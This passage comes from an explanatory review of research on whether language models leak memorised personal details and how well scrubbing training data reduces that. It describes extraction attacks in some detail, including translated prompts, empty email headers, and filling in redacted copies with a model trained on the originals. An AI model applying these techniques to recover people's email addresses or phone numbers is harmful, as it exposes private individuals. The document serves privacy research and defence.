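In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, Pellmore's single copy would be as frequent as five copies in a corpus of 500 billion. If frequency were all that mattered, the table suggests Pellmore would score slightly more than 0.65. The better-known farrier's 64 copies would be as frequent as 320 in the larger corpus, and the score would still be 1.00. Enlarging the corpus fivefold would therefore reduce Pellmore's risk from modest to slight, but would give the other farrier no protection that this test can detect. A developer would need 32 trillion tokens, about twice as many as Apertus used, to make 64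 copies as rare as Pellmore's one copy in 500 billion.

These scores measure only whether the model's behaviour reveals that a biography was in its training data, not how often an attacker could recover an email address. Detecting a biography is usually easier than recovering an address, but it is still close to guesswork when the biography appears only once in the data.

Dilution also works only if the added text contains no further copies. Wei and colleagues kept the number of copies fixed, but a developer who collects five times as many web pages will probably collect more copies of any detail that is already widespread. If the copies also increase fivefold, their frequency does not change. A larger corpus therefore most benefits private people who appear on one or two pages, and may not benefit people whose details are on many pages.

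### Details seen early or late in training

The order of the training text also affects what a model retains. Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, inserting the material during only one half or one quarter of the training. By the researchers' measures, the model given the material only in the first quarter had not memorised it by the end of training. The model given it only in the last quarter memorised more than one given the same material throughout.

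Wei and colleagues suggest placing sensitive text early in training. A developer could do this for whole sources, such as old forum posts, without finding every personal detail in them. But the model forgets the details only if they do not appear again, so a phone number in an old forum post that also appears on a later web page would get little protection. The researchers tested this only on their smaller models, and they warn that their tests show only the minimum a model has memorised.

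The Pythia results are consistent with this. Subramani and colleagues write in their abstract that memorisation increases with training, but in their detailed results the largest model's average similarity score stayed about the same between 70,000 training steps and the end of training at 143,000. Repeated details probably kept appearing in the training data during that period, which would have prevented the model from forgetting them.

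### Prompts in another language

An attacker can sometimes extract memorised personal information by prompting a model with a translation of the original text. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, using English web passages from the Pile that preceded 4,695 email addresses, 3,000 phone numbers and 9,005 Twitter handles. They prompted seven models with 200 tokens from these passages, first in English and then in French, Italian, Spanish and German translations. A search for 600 of the translations found none online, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

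The table covers four of the models. The English columns give the share of all details recovered, calculated from the published counts. The other columns give the number recovered with translated prompts as a percentage of the number recovered in English, shown as a range across the four languages.

| Model | Email, English | Email, translated | Phone, English | Phone, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
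| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 9.4% | 12–16% | 8.5% | 0–2% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 15.5% | 15–17% | 16.5% | 1–4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 7.0% | 56–59% | 12.9% | 14–29% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 7.0% | 59–69% | 9.5% | 4–21% |

GPT-Neo and GPT-J were trained mainly on English text and recovered few personal details when given translated prompts. The multilingual Llama and Qwen models recovered more than half as many email addresses with translated prompts as with English ones, and the Llama model recovered up to 91% as many Twitter handles. Nazare and colleagues conclude that multilingual training links the same content across languages, so a prompt in one language can draw out details learned in another.

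Guessing could explain part of this pattern too. A translation keeps the names of people and companies, and many email addresses and Twitter handles can be guessed from those names in any language. The researchers did not control for such clues. Phone numbers are harder to guess, and their recovery rates fell much further after translation.

Paraphrasing the prompts reduced recovery even in English. With English paraphrases, the models recovered between a quarter and a third as many email addresses and Twitter handles as with the original English text, and with paraphrases in another language, about a tenth as many. This suggests that the exact wording helps a model recall details, though a paraphrase may also end at a point where a contact detail no longer naturally comes next. The same may have happened with the German prompts for phone numbers, after which GPT-J wrote a phone number of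 any kind only 233 times, compared with 1,547 times in French.

The English results also differ from the earlier finding that models rarely reproduce phone numbers. GPT-J recovered 16.5% of them, a slightly higher rate than for email addresses. The prompts were two and a half times as long as those in the Pythia test. Longer prompts give the model more text to recognise, but they are also more likely to contain the same number or a similar one. The true rate for phone numbers remains uncertain until someone repeats the test with a control for such clues.

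### Larger and commercial models

In nearly all of these tests, the attacker already had text about the person. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) instead gave GPT-J an email header with nothing after "From", "To" and "Subject", and repeated the prompt 5,000 times. Over three runs, the replies contained an average of 374 different addresses from the Enron emails in GPT-J's training data. Because the prompt contained no personal details, this is extractable memorisation.

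Some of the matches could still be guesses rather than memorised addresses. Work addresses often combine a name with the employer's domain, so a model that has learned the pattern can produce real addresses by inventing common names. The result also depends on an unusual source, a large archive of one company's emails in which the same addresses appear repeatedly. This result does not contradict the much lower yield that Luo and colleagues obtained when they asked multilingual models for lists of addresses.

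The largest model in any of these studies has 13 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models may behave differently. Larger models memorise more, but newer models also train on far more text. Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 50 times as many as the Pythia models, so a detail that appeared the same number of times would make up a much smaller share of the training text. No published experiment shows how these two effects combine at that scale.

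Of these measurements, the Llama and Qwen results are the closest to current practice, because developers use such models in real products. However, the models' makers have not confirmed that the Pile passages were in the training data, so the recovery rates depend both on how many of the details were in the training data and on how many of those the models memorised, and neither number is known.

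There appear to be no comparable 2026 figures for closed commercial models. Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from a commercial chatbot in 2023, so these models can memorise text too. Maricato's software can test any model that returns sampled text, but an outsider who does not know the training data cannot calculate what share of it the model has memorised. The developer could run the same test on its own corpus before releasing the model.

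## Attacks on models trained with and without scrubbing

Models reproduce some of the personal details in unscrubbed training text. To measure how many of these leaks scrubbing prevents, researchers need to attack two models, one trained on the original text and the other on a scrubbed copy. Very few have done this, and the main comparison uses fine-tuned models.

### The first comparison

Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early family of OpenAI models, on three datasets: European Court of Human Rights cases, Enron emails, and Yelp reviews of dentists, psychologists and other healthcare providers. They scrubbed the text by running two NER systems together, Flair and Presidio's default, and replacing 21 types of detail with [MASK]. They trained other models with differential privacy (DP), a method that limits how much any one record can change the model, and others with both scrubbing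 and DP.

They measured leakage in three ways, which differ in what the attacker knows:

- **Extraction:** The attacker knows nothing about the contents of the training text and collects whatever personal details the model produces.
- **Reconstruction:** As described earlier, the attacker has a masked passage and tries to recover a missing detail.
- **Inference:** The attacker has the masked passage and a list of candidates that includes the right answer.

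If the training text included the page about Ruth Pellmore, an extraction attack might turn up her name among many others. In an inference attack, the attacker has the masked line about the farrier and a list of 100 names, so a random guess would be right 1% of the time.

Extraction recall is the share of the training text's details that the model produced, and extraction precision is the share of the details it produced that were in the training text.

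GPT-2 could produce a famous person's name learned in pretraining, or predict a name from a web address in the same sentence. The researchers therefore excluded any detail that the original GPT-2 could produce or predict.

A fourth test is membership inference, in which the attacker tries only to tell whether a sentence was in the training text. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, as in the experiment with invented biographies.

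The table shows the results for the court cases, using the version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters.

| Measure | No defence | DP | Scrubbing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction recall | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Extraction precision | 30% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Reconstruction accuracy | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Inference accuracy, 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Membership inference score | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
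| Perplexity | 9 or 14 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

By these measures, scrubbing stopped all three attacks on personal details. Even the 1% for inference is what guessing would give.

The full comparison covers only this size of model and the court cases, which leaked more than the other two collections. Across the three collections and three model sizes, extraction recall without a defence ranged from 6% to 23%. For the Enron emails it never exceeded about 7%, so there would have been fewer leaks for scrubbing to prevent.

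### The cost in perplexity

Scrubbing made the model worse at predicting text. Perplexity measures this as

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

A perplexity of 9 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better.

The undefended model's perplexity was 9, or 14 when the researchers masked the personal details it generated. The scrubbed model's perplexity was 16, which is much worse than 9 but only a little worse than 14.

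The comparison with 14 is fairer if a developer intends to withhold personal details anyway. It suggests that most of the loss in performance comes from withholding the details at all, rather than from removing them before training. However, masking the output gives less protection than scrubbing the training data, because memorised details stay in the model and someone who obtained a copy could still extract them.

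### Why the zero is unreliable

The result of 0% does not show complete protection, because the test was bound to give a figure close to that. The same NER systems scrubbed the training text and identified personal details when the researchers counted leaks. If these systems missed a name, it stayed in the training text. If the model then produced that name, the systems would probably miss it again, and the leak would not count. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge using the same tools for both jobs, and describe their results as a lower bound on leakage.

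To see how much this could hide, suppose the court cases contain 1,000 names, the NER systems recognise 900 of them, and a model leaks 23% of the names in its training text.

| Training text | Names present | Names leaked | Leaks counted | Reported recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 230 | 207 of 900 | 23% |
| Scrubbed | 100 | 23 | 0 of 900 | 0% |

Scrubbing cut the actual number of leaks by 90%, from 230 to 23, but going by the reported figures, it prevented all of them. The people whose names the software missed gained no privacy.

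The flaw also affects the comparison with DP. At the reported rate of 3%, a model trained with DP would leak about 30 of the 1,000 names, close to the 23 from the scrubbed model. If the NER systems had caught only 77% of the names, 230 would have stayed in the text and about 53 would have leaked, more than with DP. Lukas and colleagues cite 77% as the recall of an NER model that was not trained on hand-labelled court cases, and 84 to 93% for one that was. Scrubbing's apparent advantage over DP may therefore come entirely from how the researchers counted.

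These calculations may be too pessimistic because they assume that missed names leak as readily as the others. Missed names are often rare, and Lukas and colleagues found that a detail appearing half as often in the training data leaked about half as often. But a rare name can still leak, since their undefended models sometimes produced details that had appeared only once.

The 0% score is still reasonable evidence that scrubbing protects people whose names the software usually recognises. NER systems use context, so they may catch a name in one sentence and miss it in another. Such a name would remain in the training text and also be on the list of details to look for. The model could have leaked it in a sentence where the software recognised it, but this happened too rarely to raise the rounded score above 0%.

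A reliable count needs a list of details that does not depend on the scrubber. The Text Anonymization Benchmark provides a hand-labelled list for 1,268 of the court's roughly 11,500 cases. Lukas and colleagues found that this was too few cases to fine-tune a model with both useful accuracy and strong differential privacy. A smaller test of scrubbing alone might still have been possible.

Having fewer personal details in the training text almost certainly reduces leakage. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), for instance, reports that adding more personal details to fine-tuning text can increase extraction. It is uncertain how much leakage remains after imperfect scrubbing.

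### How readers misreport the result

In their abstract, Lukas and colleagues report that a defence "still leaks about 3%" of personal details, and that defence is DP. The figure is easy to attribute to scrubbing because the abstract first explains that scrubbing reduces leakage without preventing it. The paper contains no measured leak rate above zero for extraction from a scrubbed model. Its conclusion that scrubbing cannot fully prevent leakage rests instead on the sound argument that NER systems miss some details and models leak details that remain in their training text.

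*EL-MIA* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2025) cites the same experiment as showing that attackers can reconstruct details from pretraining corpora even when models are trained on scrubbed data. This is wrong, because the experiment concerned details in fine-tuning text, and reconstruction from the scrubbed model had an accuracy of 0%.

### Recognising a scrubbed text

Scrubbing was much less effective against membership inference, lowering the score only from 0.96 to 0.82. The attacker compares how well the target model predicts a sentence with how well other models trained on similar text predict it. Scrubbing removes a few words and leaves the rest, so the model can still be unusually good at predicting a sentence it has seen. DP reduced the score to 0.5 because it limits what the model can learn from any single record, whether or not the record contains a name.

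Lukas and colleagues found that, in models trained without a defence, the sentences most vulnerable to membership inference were usually also the easiest to reconstruct. After scrubbing, an attacker could often recognise a training sentence but could not pick the right personal detail from a list of 100.

*De-identification is not enough* (2024) also reports that membership inference was "quite successful" against a classifier trained on de-identified clinical notes. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 write new notes from key phrases in the de-identified ones. These synthetic notes were about as useful for training, but they did not stop the attack either.

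The harm from revealing that a text was in the training data depends on the data. If every record comes from a cancer clinic, showing that a patient's note was included reveals the patient's diagnosis. Membership in a web corpus usually reveals less, because the page was already public. In both cases, the attacker must already have a text to test, so the threat is narrower than that from a model that outputs names to anyone who prompts it.

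### A test with invented details

Planting invented details in the training text solves the counting problem because the researchers know exactly what they put in. Furukawa and Oprea did this in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, first posted in May 2026. They took real medical and legal questions from Reddit and assigned them to invented people. They then used a language model to extend each exchange with requests, such as drafting an email to a doctor or finding a nearby clinic, that required personal details.

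The invented details also make it easier to tell what a model learned from fine-tuning. Furukawa and Oprea point out that public collections such as the Enron emails may already have been in a model's pretraining data. An attack after fine-tuning could then recover details the model had memorized during pretraining.

The attacker looks for a particular person's details, knowing either just the name or the whole training record with its personal details removed. The table shows how often the attacker's 50 best guesses included the correct answer in attacks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the unscrubbed medical conversations.

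| Detail | Attacker knows only the name | Attacker has the redacted record |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 19.8% | 20.0% |
| City | 13.0% | 17.5% |
| Date of birth | 0.1% | 3.0% |

The redacted record hardly helped recover email addresses, which often contain part of the person's name, but it made dates of birth much easier to recover. To account for guesses, the researchers attacked the models both before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning increased recovery in nearly every setting.

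Furukawa and Oprea then scrubbed the text with Presidio and compared its output with the details they had planted. These are the results for the medical conversations. For precision, a detected detail counts as correct even if Presidio gave it the wrong label.

| Type | Precision | Masked with the right label | Masked with any label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.69 | 99% | 100% |
| Email address | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
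| Phone number | 0.99 | 78% | 99% |
| Web address | 0.63 | 100% | 100% |
| Location | 0.56 | 53% | 62% |
| Date | 0.13 | 100% | 100% |

Locations were the main gap in Presidio's masking, with 38% left in the text. Furukawa and Oprea write that nearly half stayed unmasked, but they include the 9% that Presidio masked under a wrong label, such as a street address marked as a person. Those errors matter little for privacy because the detail is still removed.

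Presidio caught essentially all the planted dates, but 87% of what it masked as dates was not planted personal information. For example, it mistook postcodes and quantities of medication for dates. A model trained on such text loses useful medical information without any gain in privacy.

The near-perfect result for names probably wouldn't hold for web text, because software generated the names to suit American users and Presidio does much worse on names from some other traditions. The accuracy figures for the legal conversations also match the medical ones in all but one cell, which is surprising for such different subjects, so they add little independent evidence.

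Scrubbing had a small effect on general measures of quality. Perplexity rose from 2.37 to 2.47 on the medical conversations and from 2.25 to 2.37 on the legal ones. The placeholders described earlier did more harm on tasks that required personal details the user had supplied. The scrubbed models gave an answer free of placeholders in only 64.3% of the medical cases and 84.8% of the legal ones, compared with 100% of both for the unscrubbed models.

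Furukawa and Oprea report no attacks on the scrubbed models. Such attacks are the most important missing result, because their list of planted details would have avoided the flaw in the earlier experiment. The accuracy figures measure what Presidio left in the text, but not what a model trained on it would leak.

Presidio masked nearly every name, so a city left in the scrubbed text would rarely appear next to the name of the person who lived there. An attacker who started from a name would probably find it much harder to recover that person's city than the share of unmasked locations suggests. The leak rate therefore can't be calculated as 38% of the rate for cities. The city could still help identify someone when combined with an age and a list of symptoms.

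### Attacks that use a redacted copy

Several studies can be mistaken for evidence that models trained on scrubbed text leak personal information. *R.R.* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a model on the original text, with every name in place, and gives the attacker a scrubbed copy. The attack recovers personal details from this "scrubbed training data". When the abstract concludes that models are vulnerable "even when training data has been scrubbed", the scrubbing refers only to the attacker's copy.

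The attacker gives the masked text to the model, collects suggestions for the missing details, and ranks them partly by comparing the fine-tuned model with the public model it came from. The table shows the percentage of details for which the top-ranked suggestion was correct. The last column covers synthetic texts from a 2024 competition on language-model privacy.

| Model | Court cases | Enron emails | Competition texts |
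|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 25.7 | 33.3 | 28.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 14.8 | 20.6 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16.4 | 25.4 | 26.4 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 11.1 | 16.7 | 22.1 |

On the largest model, the attack by Meng and colleagues recovered about twice as many details as the method of Lukas and colleagues. Some of these answers could have been guesses. Unlike Lukas and colleagues, Meng and colleagues do not describe excluding details that the public model could already supply. They also found locations easier to recover than people's names, and suggest that this is partly because large cities such as New York appear so often.

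The experiment supports a warning about publishing masked documents when outsiders can use a model trained on the originals. If a hospital trains a model on its original notes, offers the model to outside users, and later publishes the notes with the names masked, readers could use the model to fill in some of the names. Training the model on the masked notes instead would prevent this particular attack, except where the scrubber had missed a name. Lukas and colleagues tested both situations and found that reconstruction accuracy was 18% for the model trained on the original text and 0% for the one trained on masked text, though the 0% result has the same weakness described earlier.

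Web corpora pose a similar danger, even if the developer who publishes a scrubbed corpus never trained on the original. Another company may have trained a model on the same web pages without scrubbing them. If so, a user could give that model the line about the farrier from the scrubbed corpus and ask for the missing name. Scrubbing therefore protects people only from models trained on the scrubbed copy. No study described here tested this attack with a pretraining corpus.

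*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) examines the same situation with a diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion model can fill a gap using the words on both sides, which suits it to restoring masked details. In the study's scenario, a developer trains a model on sensitive text and later leaks a redacted version of that text or has to release one under a court order. After fine-tuning on the original Enron emails, a model with 8 billion parameters correctly restored 40.5% of email addresses and 28.9% of phone numbers. Before fine-tuning, it restored 1.4% and 0.3%, so guessing and earlier training explain very little of the result.

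These rates are an upper bound, because the attacker had everything in the training text except the personal details. They also come from a model trained on unredacted text, so they measure the risk without scrubbing rather than the risk that remains after it. Satvaty and colleagues also tested models trained on unredacted text. Their attacker has a sentence with one detail missing and tries to confirm whether a particular name or number belongs there.

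### No comparison at pretraining scale

No published study appears to have pretrained language models on scrubbed and unscrubbed copies of the same web corpus and then attacked both sets of models. Such an experiment would be expensive, and few developers have had a reason to run it. Subramani and colleagues observe that most builders of pretraining corpora have largely ignored filtering out personal information. The pretraining experiments described earlier, such as those on Dolma, measured the models' capabilities but not what they leaked.

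Results from fine-tuning are a poor guide to the size of the effect in pretraining. A model may train on a few thousand fine-tuning documents several times, whereas a page about a private person may appear once among trillions of pretraining tokens. Wei and colleagues note that models memorise differently in the two stages. The largest multilingual model tested by Luo and colleagues completed only about 1% of email addresses from its pretraining data, mostly with the help of clues in the prompt, so even perfect scrubbing could have prevented few leaks from that model.

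Repetition may also affect leakage differently in fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch. When Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned models, leakage rose in proportion to the number of times a detail appeared. They contrast this with an earlier study of models trained from scratch, in which memorisation of repeated passages rose faster than the number of copies. If personal details are memorised in the same way, a scrubber that removed nine of every ten copies of a phone number would cut its leakage by more than 90%. Furukawa and Oprea found no consistent relationship between repetition and leakage, but few details in their data appeared more than a handful of times.

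Wei and colleagues ran the nearest substitute for a direct test by inserting invented biographies into a pretraining corpus different numbers of times. Models trained without the insertions show what perfect removal would achieve, since they can only guess. The scores for different numbers of copies roughly indicate what imperfect removal would achieve. Suppose a filter removes 15 of every 16 copies of each biography, or about 94%. The table shows the effect of this filter, based on the membership scores for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens.

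| Copies before filtering | Copies left | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 64 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 256 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The same filter would make a biography with 16 copies almost undetectable but leave one with 256 copies easy to detect. If single details follow this pattern, a scrubber with high recall would protect most private people well, but it would protect people whose details appear many times on the web much less.

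This estimate could be wrong in either direction. A scrubber masks the details but leaves the rest of the biography, so the text would be easier to recognise than these scores suggest. The masked details would be harder to recover than the text is to recognise. The scrubber's misses are also unlikely to be random. Software that mistakes a surname for a mineral may do so on every page and leave every copy in place.

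The material for a better test already exists. Besides the invented biographies, Wei and colleagues inserted cases from the European Court of Human Rights in which people had labelled the personal details by hand. Researchers could scrub those cases with an ordinary detector, pretrain a matching model on the result, and use the human labels to count the personal details each model leaks, including any names the detector missed.

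## What happens to other people's data when some is removed

Several experiments suggest that how easily a model leaks one person's email address can depend on which other addresses are in its training text, and on what the model is trained on afterwards. The estimates so far leave this out. They assume that details scrubbers miss leak as readily as they would have without scrubbing.

### The onion effect

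The idea comes from research on image classifiers. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) trained 200,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small labelled photographs. They used membership inference to find the photographs that were easiest to recognise as training data. Most were outliers, such as atypical or mislabelled pictures. The researchers removed the 5,000 most exposed photographs, then trained and attacked new models.

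With one false alarm allowed per 10,000 photographs, the original attack recognised 1.5% of all the training photographs, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that would remain after the removal. Once the others had been removed and the model retrained, the attack recognised 0.6% of those 45,000. The overall rate had fallen by more than half, but the rate for the remaining photographs had risen sixfold. It would have stayed at 0.1% if removal had affected only the removed photographs.

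Carlini and colleagues ruled out several explanations. Removing 5,000 random photographs hardly changed the attack's success, so the smaller dataset was not the cause. Two separate sets of 100,000 models gave almost identical risk scores, so the effect was not noise. The removal also had not just freed space for the model to memorise more, because adding 5,000 unrelated outliers did not protect the remaining photographs.

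For ten of the newly exposed photographs, removing only the 25 most influential others produced more than half of the increase in risk. An unusual photograph apparently stands out less while the training set contains similar photographs that are even more unusual.

### Addresses that surface later

*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), cited earlier, looked for similar effects in language models. The researchers took email addresses from the Enron archive and checked that the models did not already produce them. They then inserted each address once into Wikipedia articles and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) on those articles. They repeated parts of the work with Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, and with congressional hearings in place of Wikipedia.

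To attack a model, the researchers gave it 25,000 prompts, each ten tokens of random web text, and searched the output for addresses from the training text. The prompts were unrelated to the addresses, so this tests extractable memorisation. They generated text both with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and with top-k sampling, which chooses at random among the k most probable tokens (here, 40).

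They saved and attacked the model ten times during each pass through the data. The model did not produce some addresses soon after training on them, but those addresses became extractable later. The researchers call this assisted memorisation, and it made up to a third of the memorisation they saw. Suppose a model has trained on Ruth Pellmore's address but does not produce it. If it later trains on another Pellmore's address, the shared surname can make Ruth's address more probable too.

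To test this explanation, the researchers took 177 such addresses, deleted text containing matching names from the most recent stretch of training, and repeated that stretch. Only 10 of the addresses could still be extracted.

The test has no control that deletes the same amount of unrelated text. In a separate test on four addresses, they replaced all the later training text with entirely different text, and the addresses surfaced in only 36% of trials. At that rate, any large change of text would have made about 114 of the 177 disappear, compared with the 167 that did. Matching names therefore probably matter, but less than the figure of 167 suggests. Better evidence comes from a simple statistical model that distinguished assisted addresses from others with the same first name, at 94% precision and 87% recall. The model relied mainly on pairs of tokens that an address shared with newly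 seen text.

Addresses also disappeared from the model's output and came back. GPT-2-XL still produced a fifth of its earliest extractable addresses at the fourth test, none at the fifth and a fifth again at the sixth. A single test can therefore miss details that a slightly later version of the model would leak. Wei and colleagues advise putting sensitive text early in training, but similar text later in training could lead the model to produce a detail again even if the detail itself never reappears in the data.

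Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, also found in fine-tuning experiments at OpenAI that how well a model appeared to memorise a planted secret could depend substantially on when the secret appeared and which other secrets accompanied it. This was true even when the number of copies stayed the same.

### Adding addresses

In a second experiment, *Privacy Ripple Effects* fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-2-XL. The first copy trained on 10% of the addresses, the second on those and another 10%, and so on up to all of them. The table shows how many addresses from a given set the attack recovered from the model trained on that set alone and from the model trained on every address.

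| Set of addresses | Sampling, this set alone | Sampling, all addresses | Greedy, this set alone | Greedy, all addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10% | 5 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| First 30% | 17 | 89 | 6 | 9 |
| First 50% | 57 | 141 | 13 | 14 |
| First 70% | 129 | 190 | 10 | 17 |
| First 90% | 216 | 251 | 16 | 21 |

With sampling, adding other people's addresses put the existing ones at greater risk. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* reports an increase of up to about 7.5 times, but that increase starts from only five addresses. For the first half of the addresses, the increase was about 2.5 times. With greedy decoding, the differences were small.

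In 41 of 45 comparisons between smaller and larger training sets, extraction was higher with the larger set. The comparisons reuse the same ten models, so they are weaker evidence than 45 independent tests, but the trend is clear. This may be partly because a model trained on more addresses writes addresses more often, which gives it more chances to produce a real one.

### Removing addresses

The third experiment resembles what a developer might do after an audit or a series of deletion requests. The researchers attacked GPT-2-XL with greedy decoding, removed every address they recovered from the training data, and fine-tuned the original model again on the rest. The new model produced addresses that the previous one had not. They repeated the cycle until the same 25,000 prompts recovered nothing more, which took four rounds. No round exposed more than roughly 0.07% of the addresses. Other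 prompts or sampling might have recovered more.

The researchers suggest that the newly exposed addresses were already close to the threshold of memorisation, because they were nearly as predictable to the original model as the addresses it leaked, and more predictable than those no model ever leaked. This would explain which addresses leaked next, but not why removing others pushed them over the threshold.

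Greedy decoding may hide some memorised addresses. It gives only one answer to each prompt, so a strongly memorised address may keep the next most probable one from appearing until someone removes the first. In that case, an attacker who sampled many answers might have found both before the removal.

Random variation between training runs could also produce new leaks. To check this, the researchers trained five more models on the unchanged data, with the same settings and the same order of text. In all five comparisons, the model trained after removal revealed more new addresses than the one trained on unchanged data.

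That control covers only the small differences that arise when graphics processors repeat the same calculation. The researchers joined the articles and cut them into blocks of 128 tokens, so removing an address probably shifted the text in every later block. The set of addresses the model produced changed readily in the first experiment, so this shift alone could have changed it here. Removing a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones, whereas removing random photographs had no such effect on the image classifiers. This difference suggests that some of the newly exposed addresses would have appeared after any change to the data. Deleting the same number of ordinary words instead would test this.

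Removing data creates another risk if outsiders can use both the original model and the model produced after the removal. According to *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025), comparing the two reveals more about which remaining records were in the training data than either model does alone.

### What this predicts for a scrubber

A scrubber removes most addresses at once, before training. The second experiment is closest to this when read in reverse, starting with the model trained on every address. With sampling, the attack recovered 283 addresses from that model.

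| Addresses removed | Total recovered, sampling | Recovered from those left in, sampling | Recovered from those left in, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 283 → 57 | 141 → 57 | 14 → 13 |
| Nine-tenths | 283 → 5 | 39 → 5 | 4 → 3 |

Removing half the addresses cut the number the attack recovered by 80%, rather than the 50% expected if each address leaked independently. The attack recovered 60% fewer of the addresses that stayed in the training data. With greedy decoding, the number recovered from this remaining group changed little. The third experiment suggests that different people within such a group may be exposed after removal, so a person whose address the scrubber missed could be newly exposed even as the average risk falls.

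A real scrubber could give different results from this experiment. The researchers chose the addresses at random, but the addresses that a scrubber misses tend to resemble each other, so training on some of them could still help the model memorise others. On the other hand, a model trained on placeholders may write them where it would otherwise have produced real addresses.

A larger experiment measured the net effect of removing whole passages of text. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) trained a classifier to predict which passages a model would memorise. They removed the riskiest tenth of the training passages, a million in all, and fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the rest. The share of passages memorised fell from 3.72% to 1.87% for computer code, from 4.87% to 2.90% for chatbot conversations, and almost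 to zero for web pages, books and mathematics. Removing a random tenth changed the share by 7% at most.

These results also allow a rough check for an onion effect. In another sample of the same code collection, the riskiest tenth contained 86% of the memorised passages. If removing that tenth had not affected the other passages, the model would have memorised about 0.6% of them, but it memorised 1.87%. For the conversations, the same calculation predicts 3.4%, more than the actual 2.90%. Removal may therefore have increased memorisation of the remaining code and reduced memorisation of the remaining conversations.

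Such protection is plausible because Borkar and colleagues found that memorised passages usually shared far more wording with the rest of the fine-tuning data than similar passages the model did not memorise. Removing repetitive text reduces this overlap.

These results don't show which effect would dominate in pretraining. The address experiments fine-tuned models on a small collection with many email addresses from one company's archive, often with the same domain and a similar format. In a web corpus, a private person's address has fewer similar addresses on the same page but far more text around it, and some addresses appear many times. Researchers could find out which effect dominates by planting invented biographies in a pretraining corpus, as Wei and colleagues did. They would keep one group of biographies in every version of the corpus, vary the number of other biographies, and measure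 how much of the first group each model leaks.

### Changes in leakage after later training

Developers normally train a model further after pretraining, and this can change what it leaks even if the new data contains none of the leaked details. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. They rewarded three models for correct answers to 1,052 questions about obscure facts. Before and after this training, they asked the models for the Enron email addresses of 200 named people, leaving out addresses that followed six common patterns, such as "firstname.surname". They also asked for lists of Enron addresses without naming anyone.

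| Model | Named people's addresses, before | After | Addresses listed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 1 of 200 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 10 of 200 | 27 | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 671 billion | 31 of 200 | 74 | 50 | 83 |

DeepSeek refused requests just as often after training, so fewer refusals do not explain its increase. The share of its listed addresses that were real stayed at 82%, which suggests the increase did not come only from invented addresses.

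The size of the increase is less certain. Zhang and Mireshghallah report each model at the point in training where it leaked most, which tends to make the effect look larger. As a control, they asked for the addresses of 100 invented people, and the models never produced one. But those addresses combined fragments of names with arbitrary numbers, so even a model that had become better at guessing real addresses would have failed to guess them.

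The paper also describes the training questions as free of personal information, but its example asks for a named person's birthday. Recalling a fact about a named person is close to the task in the attack, so training on other material, such as mathematics, might have less effect.

A similar claim about books is in dispute. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on one novelist's work made them reproduce much more of other authors' books. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objects that the main measure counts matches of only five words, when researchers usually require about 37. Cooper also objects that the prompts included detailed summaries that could reveal the wording, but accepts that fine-tuning can make a model reproduce text it memorised earlier, and cites an experiment that recovered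 newspaper articles from ChatGPT this way.

Later training does not always increase leakage. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* found that most of the Enron details a model had memorised were still recoverable after further training to follow instructions. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning increased leakage on a synthetic dataset. On a small set of pathology records, it reduced total leakage, although the model leaked more names. Further training on preferred and rejected answers reduced the leakage of names and addresses in the synthetic data. Because the effect of later training varies, a leak test on a pretrained model is a poor predictor of what the released version will leak.

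## Identification without identifiers, and the alternatives to scrubbing

Most leakage tests count direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. Even a detector that found every one would leave details that together fit only one person.

### Why a perfect detector would not be enough

Suppose a scrubber with perfect recall has processed this invented passage:

> [NAME], a farrier in Ashcombe, began taking antidepressants after the fire at her stables in March. Friends can write to her at [EMAIL].

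The argument that this passage is still not anonymous has four steps:

1. The passage keeps a job, a town and an event, because none of them is a direct identifier.
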